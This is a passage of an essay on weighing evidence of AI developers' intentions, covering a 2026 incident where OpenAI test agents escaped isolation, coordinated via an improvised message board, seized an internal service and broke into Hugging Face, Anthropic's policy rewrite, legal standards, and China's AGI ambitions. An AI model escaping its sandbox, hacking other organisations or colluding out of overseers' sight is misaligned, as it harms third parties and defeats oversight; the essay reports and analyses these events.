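Each claim needs different evidence. A critic can establish a broken commitment from the text of the promise and the company's conduct. To show carelessness, the critic also needs some idea of what a competent developer would have done. To show that Larkmoor accepted a known risk, the critic has to find out what particular people knew and when. To show intended harm, the critic needs evidence of what those people wanted. Criminal law separates the last three similarly. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 text that many American states have drawn on, distinguishes a person who should have been aware of a risk from one who consciously disregarded it, and both from one who acted in order to cause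 the result.

A developer can break a commitment without creating much risk. In its log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) still lists some small breaches it found in 2024, including a round of safety evaluations that it finished three days late. The company judged that this delay posed minimal risk. A developer that has promised nothing, however, can cause great harm without breaking any commitment. Critics who count only broken promises will therefore tend to be hardest on the companies that make the most promises.

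Warnings often use verbs that can be read as more than one claim. "Larkmoor let its model into hospital systems" could mean that the company was careless, that it took a chance, or that it wanted this to happen. A careful issuer picks the claim it can support and a verb that can mean only that.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions on their own. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured hacking skill, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to find out the most the models could do.

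The four claims depend largely on what OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
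| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement |

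Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

An issuer would have to name a commitment before saying that OpenAI broke one. OpenAI designed the tests to run in isolation, but designing them that way is not a public promise. Investigators may still identify such a promise. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

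The evidence of carelessness is strong. Staff had seen the agents misbehave in May and again in June, yet OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The company conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI had little reason to invent these dates, which make it look bad. In its defence, its staff closed the route they had found, and the agents then used a different flaw that nobody had known about. The early alerts are also easier to pick out in hindsight than they were among all the others that a large research network produces.

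Whether OpenAI accepted a known risk depends on which people at the company one means. On 27 June its on-call staff knew that agents were misusing an internal service and let the run continue, so they accepted some risk to OpenAI's own network. It is much less clear that anyone foresaw a break-in at another company. OpenAI's statement that its leaders did not grasp the problem is weak evidence, because the company would probably say so whether or not it was true. The messages in which staff gave their advice and the record of the decision to resume testing on 7 July would be far better evidence, and a subpoena might produce them.

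Nothing published so far suggests that OpenAI intended the harm. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where, according to Axios, they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents in training. The study did not examine the conduct of OpenAI's managers, so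 it can't show whether they were reckless.

Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. The company's own word, "misconfigured", implies an error rather than a risk it knowingly took. The gap between April and July could mean that Anthropic had not looked for such incidents until OpenAI's became public, or that it knew and kept quiet. Knowing when its staff first noticed would help to show which.

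Similar accidents at three developers within a few months make it more likely that the whole industry was bad at isolating its tests, and less likely that any one developer was unusually reckless. They do not show that the industry's normal practice was reasonable, because all three companies were under pressure to test and release models quickly and may have taken similar risks.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

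In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that ties safeguards to capability. For example, it required stronger protections for a model that could help people make biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the company's earlier description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

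| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not go ahead without adequate safeguards | Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, described below |
| Weaker rivals | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Stronger future safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
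| Theft of models by states | Anthropic would have to protect its more capable future models against it | Such protection is one of the industry recommendations |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that are public but not binding |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out two situations in which the company will delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Anthropic decides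 whether either situation exists, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. The protections already in place did not change. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its policy. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so crossing one did not persuade anyone else to act. Governments were moving slowly on safety, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for more powerful models. It added that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported, it also cited "heightened competition".

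Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on and that only statements of intent remained, though it credited the company with saying so openly before it had to. Mowshowitz quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. He also quoted an Anthropic researcher who had once scolded a sceptic for not seeing how clear the conditions for a pause were. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said that he had never believed in the policy.

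Whether Anthropic broke a commitment depends on what counts as a commitment. The old policy allowed the company to revise it, and its exception for weaker rivals had grown broader in 2024. Anthropic followed the procedure for changing the rules and did so before the stricter requirements took effect. But Williams and Freund, who think the change was reasonable on balance, say the company gave the impression that its pledge to pause was binding and failed to correct it. The evidence supports this criticism better than the charge that Anthropic breached the policy's text.

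A more serious accusation would be that Anthropic never intended to pause. The rewrite is weak evidence of this, since a company that was sincere in 2023 and later changed its mind would have produced much the same document. Employees' private assurances suggest that some of them believed in the pledge, but not necessarily that the leadership did. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for some models although it was not certain that they were needed. Its willingness to take on that burden counts in its favour. But the company also says that the burden was reasonable, so the episode is little evidence of whether it would have accepted the much greater burden of a pause. Records of what its founders told each other in 2023 would be better evidence.

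A reader might also suspect that Anthropic was giving way to the government, because version 3.0 took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum over military use. However, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had been pushing for it for about a year. The two limits in dispute were not part of this policy, and Anthropic kept them.

Williams and Freund also point out that the old pledge gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict promise can therefore make a company's own statements about risk less reliable. The new promises are easier to keep, so keeping them reveals less. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to release models almost regardless of the risk. He has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself,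 which gives readers a way to check his judgment.

### The SB 53 allegation against OpenAI

A developer's written commitment is stronger evidence of its intentions when the law requires the developer to keep it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance, as Fortune (2026) reported in February.

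That month the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place before release.

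OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with an ability to act independently over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

The dispute is about whether OpenAI broke a commitment, and the answer lies in a text that anyone can read. OpenAI's concession that the rule needed clarifying makes an honest misreading by the Midas Project more likely, but OpenAI also clarified the rule in its own favour just when it began to matter. A company that had always understood the rule that way would probably have published the same clarification. Drafts and emails from when OpenAI wrote the framework would show which reading it intended.

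Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and neither the Midas Project's allegation nor OpenAI's denial is a finding. Until the attorney general or a court takes a position, an accurate headline would be "Watchdog group accuses OpenAI of breaking the law," not "OpenAI broke the law." Even a finding against OpenAI would establish only that it broke a commitment, not that it knew it was breaking the law or that the model was dangerous.

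### Two ways to compile a record

Some groups gather evidence about developers over years instead of reacting to one event. In June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published *The OpenAI Files*, a website that collected news reports, court documents, open letters and company records about OpenAI's leadership, restructuring, safety practices and executives' conflicts of interest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+.

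*The OpenAI Files* is more useful for following one story in detail, because readers can trace a claim back to a lawsuit or an interview. Its weakness is that it selects for reasons for concern, and an equally thorough search of any large company would find some. Heuer's warning about analysts who collect only the evidence that fits one hypothesis applies here, even if every item on the site is true. The site also covers only one developer, so readers cannot tell which of that developer's practices are unusual.

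The index is better at showing what is unusual, because it uses the same questions for every company. But a grade doesn't show the evidence behind it. Experts judge how much each indicator counts, and companies that publish many documents may earn better marks than equally careful ones that publish few. A C+ for safety practices also reveals almost nothing about intentions, since a developer could get one through caution, neglect or a deliberate decision to do only what rivals do.

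If *The OpenAI Files* describes a practice that looks suspicious, a group preparing a warning could check the index, which may show whether other developers do the same. If they do, the practice is weaker evidence that OpenAI's intentions differ from theirs.

### Giving the accused a fair hearing

Before publishing an accusation, a group should send the developer the specific claims and allow enough time for an answer. "We plan to report that your staff knew about this on 27 June" is more likely to get a useful reply than "Would you like to comment on your safety culture?" The developer may produce a document that changes the claim, and the group should see it before publication.

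The group should then print the reply next to the claim it answers, because few people will read it at the end. It should quote the strongest part of the reply. In the SB 53 case, the strongest part is OpenAI's reading of the framework, which readers can check, rather than its general assurance that the critics are wrong. If the company refuses to answer, the group should say so without treating the refusal as a confession, because lawyers often advise companies to keep quiet.

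The group should also follow ODNI's rule of keeping information apart from judgments. "Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026" is a fact about a text, but "Anthropic never meant to pause" is an inference about the company's intentions, and the group should show readers its reasoning. Putting the two in separate sentences lets the company dispute the inference without denying the fact.

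A developer's right to reply to a report does not include a right to approve it, but METR's investigation shows how close the two can come. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, some of which METR accepted. METR disclosed this and said that it had taken no payment but had used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. It also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the text noted, and admitted that some drafting decisions were influenced by its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Because of these disclosures, readers can allow for a gentle tone and still rely on the findings.

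Issuers should also disclose their funding and rivalries. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires that organisations reviewing the company's risk reports have no financial interest in it, and that the reviewers and their superiors have no close personal relationships with its staff. Someone who accuses a developer should apply the same test to their own ties with its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's index, for example, grades Elon Musk's company xAI, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants in 2015. xAI received a D in December 2025, so there is no sign that the gift led to a good grade, but readers should still know about it.

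Advance notice is sometimes dangerous, because a company might identify a source from a document the group quotes, or destroy records once it knows what the group is looking for. In those cases, the group can paraphrase the document and give a copy of the original to a lawyer or regulator before contacting the company. If people could come to harm within hours, the group should publish at once and ask for a reply at the same time.

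### What defamation law asks of claims about motive

A false claim about motive can also lead to a lawsuit. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The Supreme Court set this standard for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and soon extended it to public figures, a group that very probably includes a company as prominent as OpenAI. On matters of public concern, the plaintiff generally must also prove that the statement is false.

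American courts also distinguish claims of fact from opinions. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that adding "in my opinion" does not protect a statement that implies a false fact. But in *Haynes v. Alfred A. Knopf* (1993), a federal appeals court wrote that anyone may speculate about a person's motives from the known facts of his behaviour. The safest wording therefore gives the facts first and presents the motive as a conclusion from them, as in "Larkmoor cancelled its testing contract a week before training began, and we think it wanted to avoid a bad result." Writing "Larkmoor's managers knew that the model would fail" suggests that the writer has seen evidence of their knowledge.

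English law is harder on the publisher. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a company must show that the statement has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. A publisher who relies on truth must then prove that the statement is substantially true, which is very hard when it concerns someone's state of mind. The publisher can instead argue that the statement was an honest opinion. For this defence, the statement must be recognisable as opinion and indicate its basis, and an honest person must have been able to hold the opinion on the facts that existed at the time. The defence fails if the publisher did not hold the opinion.

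This distinction mattered in a libel case against the science writer Simon Singh. In 2008 he wrote that the British Chiropractic Association "happily promotes bogus treatments", and the association sued him. A High Court judge read the phrase as a factual claim that the association knew the treatments were worthless, so Singh would have had to prove that it was dishonest. In 2010, after Singh had spent two years on a dispute over the word "happily", the Court of Appeal ruled that the phrase was an opinion, and the association dropped the case.

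The 2013 Act also protects a publisher who reasonably believed that publishing a statement on a matter of public interest was in the public interest. When English judges decide whether the belief was reasonable, they may consider whether the publisher asked the accused for comment and printed the gist of the answer. This defence developed from *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999), in which the House of Lords listed both factors. Giving the developer a fair hearing therefore also helps a group prepare its legal defence.

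### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Critics can face legal demands even if nobody sues them. In 2025, as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents) on several non-profit groups that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven groups, among them the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, said that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home in August. He said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

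Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

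The breadth of the requests is evidence against OpenAI's stated reason for them. If the company only wanted to know about Musk's money, it could have asked only about that. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said OpenAI also asked which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, though the group had not joined Musk's case. However, American lawyers routinely ask for far more than they expect to receive, so a company with no wish to frighten anyone would also be quite likely to make broad requests. The subpoenas did put pressure on small groups with few lawyers, but that does not prove OpenAI intended it. Critics need as much evidence for this claim as for any other about the company's motives.

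*The OpenAI Files* stated that none of OpenAI's competitors had funded or directed it, but OpenAI still subpoenaed the Midas Project. Disclosing funding in advance does not stop a company from demanding documents, but it lets a judge and the public compare the demand with the disclosure.

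## When experts read the same signals differently: is China racing to AGI?

Court documents can sometimes settle disputes about American companies, but nobody outside China's leadership sees its private papers on AI. Foreign experts come to opposite conclusions from the same published plans, speeches and purchases. Many of these are disputed signals, meaning statements or acts that informed observers read as evidence of different intentions. The argument over whether China is racing to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) depends almost entirely on such signals.

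### The 2024 claim and the replies

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, looked for the evidence on the day the report came out. His article in Obsolete, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, reported that the document's 793 pages and 344 endnotes mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Reuters had printed Helberg's sentence unchallenged in a story of about 300 words, which far more people would read than the report. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

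Lovely also found technical mistakes, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. These suggest hasty drafting but are not evidence about China. The commission's inconsistent definition of AGI is a more serious problem. In a single sentence, it described AGI both as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Readers cannot tell which Helberg thought China was racing towards.

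Lovely claimed only that the commission had published no evidence that China was racing. One reader objected that his main Chinese source, a government plan from 2017, revealed little about what Beijing now privately wanted. Lovely agreed that it was not the best guide, but he thought the commission's failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing. How convincing it is depends on how hard the commission looked. A commissioner who believed in the race had a strong reason to include proof of it. However, a public report leaves out classified material, and Lovely found remarkably little analysis of China's intentions in this one.

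The essayist Gwern Branwen replied with an account from Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcaster who had talked to investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. As Gwern summarised it, Hsu had found no interest in an AI arms race. China's leaders were thinking about chips, Taiwan and an ageing population, and were confident that China could catch up within a few years of any American breakthrough. Gwern asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two if its own race provoked China into starting one.

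Hsu's account deserves some weight because it went against his usual predictions. Gwern called him a long-time China hawk who had kept predicting that Chinese science would overtake the West. But the account reached readers third-hand, and the people a visiting American meets would be unlikely to know of a secret programme or to mention it. It also describes 2024, and a few weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, which may have changed minds in Beijing.

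### Whose intention?

"China is racing towards AGI" could mean that the Communist Party's leadership has decided to build AGI before the United States does and puts this ahead of its other aims for AI. It could also mean that a ministry or a city government is funding research towards AGI, or that Chinese companies are trying to build it. A Manhattan Project would be a response to a decision by the leadership. But much of the evidence concerns companies, and Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* warns against confusing them with the state. Xi Jinping doesn't decide every policy, and companies are under pressure from Beijing but don't take all their orders from it.

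The word AGI also causes problems. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, rejected it as ambiguous. The study instead used published sources and a list of indicators to examine who in China is taking which steps towards general AI.

| Evidence | Whose intention it bears on | Read as a race | Read another way |
|---|---|---|---|
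| The 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Party leadership and government | Leading the world in AI will require AGI | It is industrial policy with a sales target |
| Targets for using AI throughout the economy | Party leadership and government | Wide use pays for better models | The state wants productivity from the AI it has |
| The state security minister's fear of AI | One ministry | The party will want to control AGI before anyone else does | A frightened party will hold its companies back |
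| Companies that announce AGI as their goal | Those companies | The state lets them try and helps them | They are attracting staff and investors |
| State funds and computing centres | Government and state laboratories | The state is assembling the means | The sums are spread over many purposes |
| Dependence on foreign chips | Nobody's directly | China is behind but trying | China can't race, so it plans to follow |
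| The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion" | Editors of the party's main journal | The party now believes in very powerful AI | The party now fears it |

### Plans and ministries

In the 2017 plan, China's State Council (its cabinet) aimed for the country's AI theories, technologies and applications to be world-leading by 2030, and for its core AI industry to reach 1 trillion yuan by the same year. Lovely thought this target looked like ordinary industrial growth and nothing like the economic upheaval that AGI might bring. According to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), the industry ministry expected the core industry to have passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. If the ministry counts as the planners did, China reached the target five years early without building AGI. This supports Lovely's reading of the target, though planners often set modest targets while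 hoping for much more.

More recent plans concentrate on the use of AI. Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026) reports that the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The future industries that the party's Central Committee recommended for the five-year plan that began in 2026 do not include AGI. ECNS lists them as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines).

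People who think China is racing to AGI respond by citing its leaders. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which many translators render as AGI. The historian Harold James, in *人工智能大赌局* ("The great AI gamble"), writes that Xi and Donald Trump have both staked everything on AI. He cites Xi's 2018 remark that AI was a strategic lever for winning the global technology competition. But Xi could have been talking about any kind of AI, and he would have said much the same if he had wanted better factories.

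In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse. 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, explained that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without steadiness. Experts can cite the emphasis on speed as evidence that China is racing to AGI, or the emphasis on steadiness as evidence that it isn't.

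*China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (The News International, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could be an immediate risk to the party's hold on power. His ministry's job is to find threats to the party, so the warning is better evidence of the ministry's views than of the leadership's plans for AGI. It does show one reason leaders might hesitate to pursue AGI.

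### What the laboratories want

The evidence about companies is much clearer. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects more recent statements. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception, unless it was mainly for investors.

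The same people also describe what holds them back. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) includes part of AGI-Next, a meeting hosted by Zhipu and Tsinghua University in January 2026. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that Chinese researchers quickly match anything others have proved possible, but that too few take big risks on new ideas. Lin Junyang of Alibaba estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. Both men had a motive to stress shortages, since the government might relieve them. But Yao is more believable because he also blamed culture and the business environment, which a subsidy would not quickly change.

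Others in the industry doubt the goal itself. Tencent Research Institute's *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start* argues that humanity is running the wrong race. Yao also works at Tencent, so an outsider cannot report a single view as the company's, let alone as China's.

### Money and chips

A crash programme would need a great deal of money and computing power in one place. In January 2025 the state set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The next month Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years. The state has other funds, including a much larger one for the chip industry, but what is visible is mostly private companies spending their own money on services they can sell.

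In October 2026, a *People's Daily* commentary, *警惕“中国AI跑偏论”* (常言道, 2026), responded to an online claim that Chinese AI had gone off course. According to the claim, 55 percent of the tokens (the units in which AI models process data) used in China went on AI-made short dramas and other video, while 58 percent of American tokens went on programming, research and business automation. The commentary pointed to a new pool of 100,000 AI chips and a Shanghai laboratory's plan to use AGI for science, and called the AI competition a marathon. Someone looking for evidence that China is racing to AGI could cite all three. But xAI was already running 100,000 Nvidia chips at a single site in 2024, and the commentary gives neither the type nor the speed of the Chinese chips.

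The commentator is right to object to the token figures, because they measure what customers use, not what a country's researchers are trying to build. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *官媒：中国AI发展未跑偏 无需崇洋媚外* (2026), the commentary added that video takes far more tokens than text. Anyone who cites such figures to show that China is not racing to AGI makes the same mistake as those who cite them to show that its AI development has gone astray.

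China's dependence on foreign chips limits its capabilities but doesn't reveal its leaders' intentions. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in a party magazine in June 2026, 杨 conceded that China still relied on others for high-end training chips and that most major breakthroughs in AI theory had come from the West. He hoped the pressure would lead China to a cheaper method than piling up computing power. Hsu likewise argues, in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, that American export controls pushed Chinese chip companies to work together.

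China's treatment of the foreign chips it could buy is more informative. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have let its companies buy every chip they could get. Beijing seems to have preferred to build up its own chip industry, even if its AI developers had less computing power for a while. This is some of the best evidence against a state race in the near term, although a government that expected the race to last ten years or more might do the same.

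### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published an article about a possible "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI's abilities. The article warned that AI might develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown.

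The Chinese phrase is *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers took to mean a looser "intelligence burst". *Baofa* is an everyday word for an eruption or a sudden boom, such as a boom in sales. The surrounding text favours the stronger translation, "intelligence explosion", because it discusses machines with their own goals, which a writer would not bring up when describing a boom in the AI industry. An issuer quoting the phrase should still print the Chinese and mention the other reading.

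*Qiushi* is the journal of the Central Committee, so its editors are unlikely to have printed something the leadership rejects. This doesn't make the article policy, and some may read it as the journal's own view. Party media had already discussed the subject. In January the *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and the AI researcher Zeng Yi. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 钟 (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, on *Qiushi*'s website, that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk. 钟 blamed the incident partly on lax American regulation, but insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer.

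*Qiushi*'s website also republishes articles from elsewhere, which can mislead a hurried reader. Two weeks after the November article, it posted *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (张, 2026), which calls for stronger safety rules. 张 heads a provincial academy in Guangxi, and the *People's Daily* had already published the piece. The headline "*Qiushi* demands AI controls" would wrongly attribute 张's argument to the journal's editors. 张's article lists systems escaping control among the risks of AI but does not mention an intelligence explosion, so not every official writer was using that stronger phrase yet.

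People who doubt there is a race read the November article as a sign of caution. People who believe in one could say that only those who expect very powerful AI worry about an intelligence explosion, and that a party expecting it would not want the Americans to have it first. Both readings are reasonable. The article is good evidence that senior party editors take such AI seriously, but only weak evidence of what the leadership will do about it. The editors may also have had foreign readers in mind, since the article appeared just before Xi and Trump's summit in Shenzhen, after which Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

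### The best case on each side

People who believe China is racing to AGI have a better argument than Helberg's. Several large Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI, and the Communist Party can direct those companies when it chooses to. The party has wanted world leadership in AI since 2017 and would have no reason to announce a crash programme, just as the United States did not announce the Manhattan Project. If Washington waits for proof, it may find out too late. "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a version of this argument. He writes that "once the CCP wakes up to AGI" it will have a clear path to being competitive. This implies that the party had not yet woken up, so the essay is a forecast and does not support Helberg's claim about the present.

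Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, looks first at what the state funds. In 2025 he and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described government support for every part of the AI industry, from chips and research to applications, but concluded that private companies were responsible for most of China's progress. Their strongest point for the sceptics is that the state supports the growth of a whole industry instead of concentrating its resources on one breakthrough. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng approves of this as a pragmatic choice of useful systems over speculative attempts at AGI.

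Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, asks where the story of the race came from, and the title of his 2025 paper calls it "the most dangerous fiction". His best argument is that a race needs two competitors, and the evidence that China seeks decisive superiority through AGI is thin compared with the evidence of American companies and officials announcing that aim for themselves.

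The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes a middle position. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that China's approach to AGI is messy and still developing. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. CNAS still wants Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first.

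CNAS's reading probably fits the evidence best. The companies' ambitions are clear and the leadership's interest is growing, but the published targets and the order about Nvidia's chips both suggest that the government has other priorities.

### Four ways to misread the evidence

People easily mistake goals for results. "China will lead the world in AI by 2030" describes what the State Council wanted in 2017, and the 90 percent target for AI use is also a hope. People also make the reverse mistake of inferring a plan from a success. A strong model from Moonshot, the Beijing company behind Kimi, shows what its engineers can do, but the company may have built it only to win customers.

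Commentators also mistake one speaker's views for state policy. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that China should not restrict AI's development because of one fear or another. A headline such as "Beijing rejects limits on AI" would present an adviser's opinion as a government decision. It would also leave out that, according to SIA.RU's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, he supported limits on systems that might change their own goals.

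Whether a Chinese text seems to describe a race to AGI can depend on how it is translated. The term the Politburo used in 2023 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, the kind that already answers questions and writes code. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜中國AI的開放邏輯* (2026), a reprint from an outlet of the state broadcaster, uses the same term in a sentence about where the industry is heading. Translating that sentence as "the industry is accelerating towards AGI" suggests a race, while using "general-purpose AI" suggests a business trend. The next sentences question whether ever more computing power is the right path, so the passage is not a call for a sprint under either translation.

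Experts also disagree about what it means if Beijing seldom mentions AGI, with one side seeing concealment and the other lack of interest. Official silence would be common in either case, so it is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. In September 2026 Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like calling AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, and neither confirmed nor denied his account. Diplomats avoid contradicting a president they have just negotiated with, so the reply doesn't reveal Xi's opinion.

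### Grading the source and the claim

Intelligence services have long used a two-part grade, often called the Admiralty code, so that a bad claim doesn't gain credibility from a good source. A letter from A to E rates how reliable the source has been, and a number from 1 (confirmed by independent sources) to 5 (improbable) rates the claim. F means the source can't be judged, and 6 means the claim can't be. A doubtful rumour from a usually reliable source would be graded B4, and a habitual liar's claim that satellites confirm would be graded E1.

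The table applies the code to four claims from the dispute. Another grader might differ by a step.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Qiushi* published a warning about an "intelligence explosion" | A1 | The journal is the best source for its own contents, and several readers of Chinese have discussed the text |
| Zhipu wants its next model to train itself | B3 | The company knows its plans but gains from exciting investors |
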